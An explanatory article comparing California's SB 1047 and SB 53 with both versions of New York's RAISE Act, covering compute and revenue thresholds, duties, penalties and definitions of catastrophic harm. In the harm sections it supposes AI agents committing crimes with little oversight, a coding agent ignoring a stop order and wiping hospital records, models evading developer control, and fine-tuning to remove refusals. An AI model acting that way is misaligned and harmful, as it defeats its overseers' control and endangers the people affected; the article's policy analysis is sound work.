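# SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act: how three frontier AI safety bills are designed

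## The three bills and the ideas needed to compare them

SB 1047 and SB 53, from California, and the RAISE Act, from New York, are US state bills that set rules for companies developing the most powerful artificial intelligence models. They address large-scale disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no human in charge. They do not cover bias, privacy or copyright. SB 1047 never became law, SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 in a form very different from the one New York's legislature first passed.

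### The texts in order

SB 1047 is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024 and the Senate a day later, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. It would have required developers to take reasonable care that their largest models did not cause mass casualties or comparable damage, to hire an outside auditor every year, and to keep the ability to shut their models down. No regulator or court applied the bill, so the only guide to its meaning is the enrolled text, the final wording that both chambers approved.

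Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the next year. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's general duty of care and its auditor and shutdown requirements. Instead, it requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow that plan, and report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES).

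New York's legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, between the veto and that signature. The timing influenced the bill's wording. As passed, RAISE repeats some of SB 1047's definitions word for word, follows its list of safety incidents closely, and forbids a developer to release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", a term SB 1047 also uses. The bill reached Governor Kathy Hochul only on 9 December, and she signed it on 19 December, according to the legislative record in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. By then California had a frontier AI law, and Hochul wanted New York's to resemble it.

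The fourth text, RAISE as amended, is New York State Senate bill S8828 (2026), whose companion bill in the Assembly is A9449. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* records that the bill passed the Senate on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly on 11 March, and that Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amended text keeps the RAISE name, the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a few other parts of the earlier text, but most of the rest comes from SB 53.

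The European Union's AI Act applies to many of the same companies. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and heavier duties on providers of the most capable ones. Providers can show they comply by following the voluntary EU Code of Practice.

### Why the RAISE Act exists in two versions

A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can sign it on condition that the legislature passes a second bill changing the first. The second bill is called a chapter amendment, because each enacted bill becomes a numbered "chapter" of that year's laws. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide from the open-government advocacy group Reinvent Albany, gives an invented example. The legislature votes to cut the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor wants to avoid the bad press of a veto, so she signs in exchange for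 a promise to raise the limit to $12,000 the following session. The parties negotiate these deals in private, and as far as the group knows, they are handshake agreements. As of 2023, the group had never heard of a chapter amendment being stopped or vetoed.

In her approval memo for the RAISE Act, Hochul wrote that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). She signed it on the basis of an agreement on "certain clarifications", but the changes were larger than that word suggests. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she opened the talks with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, and that legislators then bargained some stricter terms back in. These included the 72-hour deadline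 and a new office to administer the law, DIGIT, inside the state's Department of Financial Services. S8828 repeals the whole article in the December text and replaces it with a new one.

Two different laws are called the RAISE Act, the one Hochul signed in December 2025 and the one that binds developers from January 2027. The first bans the release of unreasonably dangerous models and sets penalties of up to $30 million. The second has no such ban and caps penalties at $3 million.

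Commentary from this period often mixes up different versions of the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's client alert, has a comparison chart that pairs the coverage test and harm threshold of RAISE as passed with the fines and the new office from the amendment, a combination that no bill ever contained. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) states that the original act required an annual independent audit and protected whistleblowers. Both provisions were in the bill as introduced, but amendments removed them before the legislature passed it, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains.

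### Eight days in March 2026

Commentators seem to have overlooked a gap in the handover between the two versions. RAISE as passed was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026, counting from 19 December 2025. The state's official online code gave the same date in its entry for one of the act's sections, the New York State Senate's *Severability* (2025). The replacement did not reach Hochul until 20 March, and she signed it a week later.

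Until the governor signs a chapter amendment, the original bill is the law, as Reinvent Albany puts it. S8828 moves the RAISE Act's start date to 1 January 2027, but that change took effect immediately on 27 March 2026, and the bill has no clause that backdates it. On a plain reading, the stricter original act, with its ban on unsafe releases and its $30 million penalty ceiling, was in force in New York from 19 to 26 March 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists it that way in *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force (SB 6953B/AB 6453A)*.

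This was probably an accident of timing. S8828 refers to the December law as not yet in effect, which suggests that its drafters expected a signature before 19 March. A court would have to decide whether the attorney general could still sue over a model released during those eight days, but the question is fairly academic. The code now carries only the amended article, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no RAISE duty binds anyone until then.

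### Technical terms

Training a model is a very long calculation that adjusts billions of numbers until the model handles its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that calculation, and all four texts set their main threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. SB 1047 also regulates large "computing clusters", which it defines as linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. The smallest cluster that fits this definition would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer.

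Compute is a practical measure for a statute to use because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But it is only a loose proxy for how dangerous the model is, because it measures the amount of computation used in training.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They are stored as files, and anyone who has a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the company that made it. All four texts therefore include unauthorised access to weights among their reportable incidents, though they attach different conditions.

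Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it usually costs far less than the original training. SB 1047 defines it as adjusting the weights by exposing the model "to additional data". A hospital might fine-tune a general model to read medical notes, and someone else might fine-tune the same model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. A drafter has to decide whether the computing used for fine-tuning counts towards the threshold, and whether a person who fine-tunes somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties.

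An open-weight release lets anyone download a model's weights. The usual alternative is for the company to keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. After an open release, it can't do any of this with copies that other people have downloaded. SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have covered only models and copies "controlled by a developer", so it would not have applied to those downloaded copies. SB 53 and RAISE as amended treat an open release like any other deployment, because their definitions of "deploy" include letting third parties modify or copy a model.

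### Legal terms

A civil penalty is money that a court orders a violator to pay to the state. It involves no criminal conviction, and it differs from damages, which compensate a victim. For the main penalties in all four texts, the state's attorney general must sue and win. The statutes set maximum amounts, and the court can order less.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys one is in contempt of court. Injunctions matter most while a dangerous model is still in use, because they can take the model off the market, while a penalty only makes the company pay for the violation. SB 1047 and RAISE as passed both let the attorney general ask for an injunction. The penalty sections of SB 53 and RAISE as amended provide only for monetary penalties, although SB 53 separately allows injunctions to protect employees who report dangers.

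The biggest difference among the bill texts is between a duty of care and a duty to disclose. A duty of care requires a developer to take reasonable precautions against harm, and a court judges what the developer did. A duty to disclose requires the developer to publish certain information truthfully.

Suppose a developer publishes a plan that covers every topic the law lists and promises two days of testing for biological-weapons risk. The company runs the two days of tests, reports the results honestly and releases the model, and a user then builds a weapon with its help. The company has met its duty to disclose. Under a duty of care, a court would also ask whether a careful developer would have tested for longer, however honest the plan was. Conversely, a company with excellent safeguards that forgets to publish its plan has broken a duty to disclose, even though it has harmed nobody.

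SB 53 goes beyond disclosure, because a large developer must also "comply with" the plan it publishes. If the company in the example had promised two weeks of tests and run only two days, it would have broken the law. But the developer decides what to promise, and SB 53 sets no minimum for how much testing the plan must include.

### The four texts side by side

Each cell in the table gives only the main rule. The incident deadlines, for example, leave out the 24-hour limit that SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act set for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

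| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers above $500 million in revenue | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | As SB 53, for models with a link to New York |
| **Core duty** | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a risk plan and follow it | Publish a safety protocol; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a risk plan and follow it |
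| **Incident deadline** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Audit** | Yearly, by an outside auditor | None | None | None |
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to shut its models down | None | None | None |
| **Overseer** | Attorney General; Board of Frontier Models | OES | Attorney General; Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | DIGIT |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

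The maximum penalties in SB 1047 and in RAISE as passed are more alike than the penalty row suggests. SB 1047's percentages apply only to violations that cause harm or threaten it imminently. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the least expensive kind that its main test would cover, they come to $10 million and $30 million, the same as RAISE's fixed sums. For a model that cost $1 billion, SB 1047's maximums would have been ten times as high, while RAISE's would not have changed.

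## Which models and companies are covered

All four texts use a threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047 and RAISE as passed combine it with training cost, while SB 53 and RAISE as amended combine it with the developer's revenue.

### The cost test in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if that computing cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated this cost using the average market price of cloud computing (renting machines in someone else's data centre) on the day training began, even if they owned their chips and had spent a different amount.

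Whether 10^26 operations cost $100 million depends on the rental price. Suppose each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, which is about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a common training chip in 2024. Then the run takes

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

SB 1047 covers the model only if the price per chip-hour is above about $1.44. The run costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour and about $97 million at $1.40. These prices are illustrative, but the total is of the right order. *Data on AI Models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, put the cost of a model with a tenth as much compute at tens of millions of dollars in 2025.

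The price of an operation tends to fall as chips improve, and the bill would have raised the $100 million every year with inflation. Both effects increase the amount of computing a developer could use before the bill applied. At $1 per chip-hour, for example, a developer could have used 1.44×10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. The bill also let developers estimate the cost themselves, as long as the estimate was reasonable, so a company near the threshold would have had some room to argue that its model fell below it.

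SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters, even if they train no models themselves. They would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. The other three texts don't regulate companies for renting out computing.

### Fine-tuned copies under SB 1047

A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning would have become a developer with the full set of duties. On the assumptions above, 3×10^25 operations cost about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the $10 million condition would rarely have excluded a model that met the compute threshold.

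SB 1047 also extended a developer's duties to copies of its model with little or no modification, which the bill called "covered model derivatives". These were unmodified copies, copies with changes "unrelated to fine-tuning", copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

Read literally, that last item leaves out almost all fine-tuning. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million buys about 7×10^24 operations, so the clause covers only fine-tunes that use between 7×10^24 and 3×10^25 operations. If someone spends $50,000 fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, the result is neither a covered model nor, on the literal wording, a derivative, unless they also combine it with other software.

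This looks like a drafting mistake. The natural scheme would treat a large fine-tune as a new model and a small one as a derivative, and the drafters seem to have put the $10 million condition in the wrong place. A court might well have corrected it, because the bill called for a liberal reading. Other clauses would also have limited the damage, because they would have required developers to protect their models against unsafe "post-training modifications", a term that includes fine-tuning regardless of cost, and to explain how their tests dealt with the risk.

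### Distilled models in RAISE as passed

The S6953-B version of New York's RAISE Act has the same main test as SB 1047, which is that training a model takes more than 10^26 operations and costs more than $100 million. It defines the cost more narrowly, as the computing for "the final training run" at average published US cloud prices, excluding failed attempts and earlier experiments.

The RAISE Act has a rule for knowledge distillation but none for fine-tuning. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" so that the student ends up with similar abilities. A student of a frontier model also counts as a frontier model if the computing power used to train it costs more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6×10^24 operations, less than a twenty-fifth of the main threshold.

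The duties fall only on a "large developer", though, meaning someone who has trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A startup that distils another company's model for $6 million would have to do this 17 times to qualify. In practice, the distillation clause mainly adds smaller models from companies the law already covers because of their large ones. That is still useful, since many of the models the public uses are distilled.

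Under RAISE as passed, if a developer transfers all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the recipient replaces it as the large developer. A licence to use the model would not have this effect.

### Compute and revenue in SB 53 and RAISE as amended

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) dropped the cost test. It defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. RAISE as amended copies these definitions. Because a foundation model must be general, a specialised model for designing proteins would fall outside both laws even if it were trained above the threshold, whereas SB 1047 and RAISE as passed apply to AI models of any kind.

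Both laws add the compute used in the original training run to the compute used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a company trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and then uses another 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1×10^26, so the finished model is a frontier model even though neither stage reached the threshold. This rule matters more as developers put more of their computing into the later stages.

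Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, whose basic duties are to publish a short transparency report, report critical safety incidents and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These duties can apply before training is finished, because the definition includes a person who has begun training and intends to use enough compute. RAISE as passed covers a developer only once it "has trained" a frontier model.

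A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a large corporation counts as large. A minority investor's revenue doesn't count unless the investor has control. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI. A frontier developer that passes $500 million during 2026 becomes large on 1 January 2027 and must then publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Civil penalties under both laws apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that ignores its basic duties faces no fine under these provisions.

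### Building on someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune open-weight models, and Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, points out that SB 53's cumulative rule might make some of them frontier developers. Airbnb, for example, makes heavy use of Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tunes a Qwen model for customer service, and the compute used to train the original model counts toward Airbnb's total, Airbnb "might technically qualify" as a frontier developer. Airbnb could not easily check whether it does, because Alibaba did not disclose Qwen's training compute.

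The definition of a frontier developer, which Curl doesn't discuss, largely answers this worry. The threshold applies to the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use" on the model, which suggests that only the developer's own compute counts. Alibaba, not Airbnb, used the compute for the original training. On a plain reading, a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model may still be a frontier model, but the company that made the copy is not a frontier developer unless its own work took more than 10^26 operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets New York's law similarly, as excluding companies that only use, host, license or build applications on models that others developed.

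This reading exempts Airbnb, but Curl notes that it also exempts companies whose main business is AI products if they build on someone else's model. They can heavily modify a powerful open model and release the result without any duty under either law. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, a coding startup, used the Chinese model Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2. Even if the Kimi model passed 10^26 operations, Cursor would owe California no transparency report for Composer 2 unless Cursor itself used that much compute. SB 1047 would have covered a company in this position once its fine-tuning reached 3×10^25 operations, less than a third as much.

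Curl suggests counting all the compute behind a model but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI business. That would exclude Airbnb but not Google, though it would require amending the statute and defining "substantial".

### Territory and exemptions

Both New York texts cover a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in the state. This excludes very little, because a San Francisco company that sells access to customers in Manhattan has deployed its model partly in New York, and anyone in the state can run a copy of a model whose weights have been released. The clause mainly exempts developers that keep a model inside their own offices elsewhere or refuse New York customers. Neither California text has a territorial clause, so their reach depends on the general limits on a state's power to regulate conduct outside its borders.

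The academic exemption changed between the two New York texts. RAISE as passed excludes accredited colleges and universities from the term "large developer" to the extent that they do academic research, wherever they are. The amended text, which the New York State Senate printed as S8828, exempts only those "in New York state", so by its wording it covers research at Columbia but not at Stanford. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. Gluck's (2026) chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, describes the amended exemption as covering accredited colleges and universities and omits the geographical limit.

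SB 1047 and SB 53 have no academic exemption. However, SB 1047 defines a "person" as an individual, company or other nongovernmental organisation, so a public university could have argued that the bill did not apply to it. Both California texts also do not apply where they strictly conflict with a developer's contract with a federal agency, an exception that neither New York text contains.

### Four developers under each text

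The table applies the four texts to invented developers. The giant lab trains a model with 10^27 operations and earns $20 billion a year. The startup has raised billions from investors, has $20 million in revenue and trains a model with 2×10^26 operations, which costs $278 million at $2 per chip-hour. The retailer earns $10 billion and spends $2 million fine-tuning another company's open-weight frontier model. The university, a private one in California, trains a general-purpose model with 2×10^26 operations for research. All four models are in use in New York.

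| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Giant lab** | Covered | Covered, all duties | Covered | Covered, all duties |
| **Startup** | Covered | Covered, basic duties | Covered | Covered, basic duties |
| **Retailer** | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **University** | Covered | Covered; all duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Exempt for academic research | As SB 53 |

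The policy changed most for startups with large investments but little revenue. SB 1047 and RAISE as passed treat such a startup like a giant lab if it has spent enough on computing. SB 53 and RAISE as amended let it release an equally powerful model without a risk plan, because that requirement depends on revenue, which excludes investors' money.

Whether the retailer counts as a developer under SB 1047 depends on how much it fine-tunes. If it spent $42 million and used 3×10^25 operations on fine-tuning, it would have counted as one, but it still would not under the other three texts.

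Under SB 53, the university could have more duties than the startup, because the law doesn't define "gross revenues" and a large private university can take in well over $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. The case is hypothetical for now, since few universities could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run, but RAISE includes an exemption for it.

### Who can change the thresholds

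Under SB 1047, California's Government Operations Agency would have issued binding regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, to update the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning. A new expert board would have had to approve them. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7.2×10^25 operations. Lowering the compute threshold below that figure would have added no models, because they would have failed the $100 million cost test. The agency could still have excluded more models by raising the compute threshold.

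Under SB 53, only the legislature can change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, although Curl writes as if the California Department of Technology could. The department must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update them. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply and whether outsiders can check. It accepted public comments for its first report until 1 June 2026.

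An earlier, stronger draft of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million and let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The drafters raised the threshold to $500 million and removed that power in response to opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

RAISE as passed has no procedure for updates. RAISE as amended allows DIGIT to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article" and to consider extra reporting and publication requirements. This rulemaking power probably lets the office explain how to count compute in a doubtful case. It doesn't obviously let the office replace 10^26 with another number or extend the law to the startup's risk plan, because the legislature wrote those limits into the statute and gave the office no power to amend them. From 2028 the office can recommend changes in its annual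 report, but the legislature would have to pass them.

### Do compute, cost and revenue track danger?

Compute has advantages as a first filter besides being known early. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that it is the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, partly because it correlates with capability and risk and because outsiders can verify it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, adds that thresholds limit the burden of regulation. Without one, every developer might have to test its models just to learn whether the law applied.

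Newsom had questioned whether cost and compute, rather than a system's actual risks, should determine who is regulated. Two months earlier, Hooker (2024) had raised a similar doubt in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asking whether a model's risk changes at some particular amount of compute.

Later evidence has strengthened this objection. In a 2025 essay written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which the company probably made by giving GPT-4o extra training in step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering, which uses no training compute. The reasoning training probably added less than 10% to the original training compute. The same amount of training compute can therefore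 produce very different models, depending on how the developer uses it.

Distillation creates another problem for the two enacted laws. A company could train a huge teacher model, keep it internal and release a student model that took 5×10^25 operations. The company would still be a frontier developer because of the teacher, and a large one would still need a risk plan that covers the teacher's internal use. But it would not have to publish a transparency report for the student, the only model of the two that the public can use. RAISE as passed closed this gap, but the amendment reopened it. Companies can also train their models on the outputs of another company's strong model. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, a US startup, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling, a model released in July 2026. The cumulative rule does not clearly count the compute used to train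 Kimi toward Inkling's total.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, is the best recent example of compute efficiency. Its president told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute". In July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked the company's new K3 model third in peak performance, behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's best, although Chinese labs have far less compute than American ones. This doesn't prove that K3 used fewer than 10^26 operations. If it did, neither SB 53 nor RAISE as amended covers it, though both would cover a weaker, less efficient model that exceeded that threshold.

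Outsiders often can't tell whether a model has crossed the compute threshold. When Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores, the result is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. In mid-2025 it estimated that Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4 with between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 operations, a range that includes the legal threshold of 10^26. The developer knows the true figure, so a regulator who suspects that an unregistered company has crossed the threshold would need to get the figure from that company.

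A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first known model above 10^26 operations. It projected about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and over 200 by the start of 2030. The number of companies will be smaller. New York will soon have an actual count of the largest companies. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027 and that DIGIT must publish the list.

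The cost test in SB 1047 and RAISE as passed would have slowed this growth, but for a reason unrelated to safety. As chips got cheaper, $100 million would have bought more operations, so the test would have exempted larger and larger models. A compute threshold that tracked danger would probably have to fall over time instead, because better training methods let developers get more capability out of each operation.

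Revenue is the weakest proxy of the three. It shows whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff, which is a fair reason to spare small firms some paperwork, but it reveals almost nothing about the model. According to SB 53's findings, smaller companies or models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk "in the future", which may require new legislation. That risk may come soon. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives an October 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by only six to seven months. Some open-weight developers are large companies, so the lag doesn't measure what small firms can build themselves. But it does mean that a startup can download a model with abilities that only the richest labs had half a year earlier, and build on it without reaching the compute or revenue threshold.

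## What harm the laws are meant to prevent

Most duties in the four texts depend on a definition of large-scale harm, although SB 53 and RAISE as amended also require developers to report some incidents that injure only one person. SB 1047 and RAISE as passed both target "critical harm" but define it differently. SB 53 and RAISE as amended share a definition of "catastrophic risk".

### Critical harm in SB 1047

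Under the California Legislature's 2024 text, a harm is critical if a covered model or a derivative caused it or "materially enabled" it, and if it takes one of these forms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that the model carries out or gives "precise instructions" for
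- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model that acts with "limited" human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of "comparable severity"

The bill doesn't define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether 20 deaths were enough. The crime has to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

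SB 1047's definition is the only open-ended one of the three, because it includes a clause on harms of comparable severity. If a model helped a group plan a bombing with ordinary explosives that killed 200 people, SB 1047 could cover it under that clause, but nothing in the other two bills would. The drawback is that a developer could not have listed in advance every harm it had to guard against.

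### Critical harm in RAISE as passed

The New York State Senate's S6953-B covers only harm that kills or seriously injures 100 or more people, or causes at least $1 billion in "damages to rights in money or property". The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts with "no meaningful human intervention" and does what would be a crime if a human did it.

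Cyberattacks have no clause of their own, so the natural reading is that an attack counts only if the model carries it out by itself. The crimes do include "aiding and abetting", and the attorney general could argue that a model that coaches hackers is aiding them. But the hackers' requests look like meaningful human intervention, which weakens the argument.

### Catastrophic risk in SB 53 and RAISE as amended

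The California Legislature's SB 53 defines a risk where the older texts define a harm. The risk must be "foreseeable and material". It must be a risk that the way a developer develops, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of this must arise from a "single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

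- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), bill S8828, repeats this definition. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the casualty figure at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis from July 2025. The drafters later widened the definition, although they narrowed much of the rest of the bill.

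The newer definition lists far fewer crimes than the older texts. If an AI system running a chemical plant recklessly vented toxic gas and killed 120 workers, RAISE as passed would cover it, because recklessness is enough. The newer definition would cover it only if the conduct amounted to murder or assault, which is harder to show, or if the system was also evading control.

None of the texts explains how to decide whether a machine had the state of mind that a crime requires. A June 2024 draft of SB 1047 dealt with this by supposing a human "with the requisite mental state", but the final bill dropped those words.

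### How likely the risk must be

Neither SB 53 nor RAISE as amended defines "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a competent developer could have anticipated it, even if the developer in question didn't. "Material" excludes trivial risks but sets no numerical threshold. A release with a 0.1% chance of causing 10,000 deaths has an expected toll of ten deaths, and it is unclear from the wording whether that risk is material.

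The older texts forbid a release only if the risk of critical harm is "unreasonable", which lets a court consider what the developer could have done about the risk and probably the model's benefits. A risk can be material and still reasonable. For example, SB 1047 might allow the release of a model that greatly speeds up vaccine research and slightly helps weapon makers, while SB 53 would still require a large developer to address the weapons risk in its framework.

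### How closely the model must be tied to the harm

In ordinary language, enabling a harm means making it possible, or at least much easier, while contributing to it means being one of several causes. Suppose trained chemists use a model to save a month's work on a nerve agent they could have made without it, then use the agent in an attack. The model contributed to the attack, but its developer could argue that the model didn't enable it.

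SB 53 offsets this looser causal test by setting a higher bar for the help a model gives. Gluck's chart treats "expert-level assistance" as a lower bar than RAISE's "materially enable", but SB 53 requires both expert-level help and a material contribution. This could matter in cases like the MIT classroom exercise described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Within an hour, students had used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and to find DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders. Finding a careless supplier takes little expertise, yet it could be the step an attacker was missing. Help with that step alone might "materially enable" an attack without being "expert-level".

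All four texts include the developer's storage of the model, so a harm can meet the definition even if the developer never released the model, for example when a thief steals the weights and uses them to build a weapon. SB 1047 also lists the model's "creation" and SB 53 its "development", so both clearly cover harm that a model does during training. RAISE as passed lists only use, storage and release.

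Business groups asked for SB 53 to exclude models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. The final text has no such exclusion, so a developer that releases open weights must consider the foreseeable risk that others will remove the safeguards.

RAISE as passed has a further test for harm that another person inflicts. The harm counts against the developer only if:

- the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it
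- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities
- better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it

The word "probable" could defeat much of the law's purpose. Suppose a release has a 2% chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 10,000 people. Most people would call that risk unreasonable, but the attack is not probable. On a strict reading, the harm would not be attributed to the developer, and the ban on unreasonably risky releases would not apply. A court might well read the word more loosely, since otherwise the ban would rarely cover misuse by humans.

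### Human oversight and loss of control

The difference between "limited" and "no meaningful" oversight matters most for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Suppose a gang picks a target, leaves an agent to work on the attack for a weekend and approves two of its steps. This is limited oversight, so SB 1047's clause on crimes fits. Whether it is "no meaningful" oversight depends on whether the gang made real decisions or just clicked "yes". (Gluck's chart gives the RAISE test as "limited human intervention", but the bill has "no meaningful".)

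RAISE as passed mentions only intervention, while SB 53 also mentions oversight and supervision. If an employee reads an agent's logs all day but never steps in, there is some oversight but no intervention, so the agent's crimes could count under RAISE as passed and fall outside this part of SB 53. SB 53 also doesn't specify whose oversight matters. Read literally, its definition excludes an attack closely supervised by a criminal, just as it would if the supervisor were a safety engineer.

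The clause on evading control can apply without a crime or a lack of oversight. For example, it applies if a coding agent ignores its user's order to stop and wipes a hospital chain's records, provided the casualties or property loss are large enough. Evading the user's control is sufficient, so the clause also covers downloaded copies of open-weight models, which their developer no longer controls. The case is harder when a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. The better reading is that the user, not the model, has evaded the developer's control, since the model is doing what its user wants.

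SB 1047 and RAISE as passed have no such clause, so a runaway model would have to meet one of their other tests.

### What the definitions exclude

SB 1047's drafters didn't want developers to be held responsible for repeating dangerous information that is already in libraries. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that an early draft covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. This exemption was too broad, and might have applied to a robot that stabbed people, because its creator could have used a knife instead. The committee replaced the test with an exclusion for publicly accessible information, but admitted that this was imperfect, partly because the information online might itself have come from another advanced AI.

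The final SB 1047 excludes information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. A chatbot below the bill's thresholds could be such a source. SB 53 and RAISE as amended exclude only information available "in a substantially similar form" from a source that is not a foundation model, so another general-purpose chatbot's answers don't trigger the exclusion, whatever its size. But if someone posts those answers on a website, the website is arguably a separate source, in which case the problem the committee identified remains.

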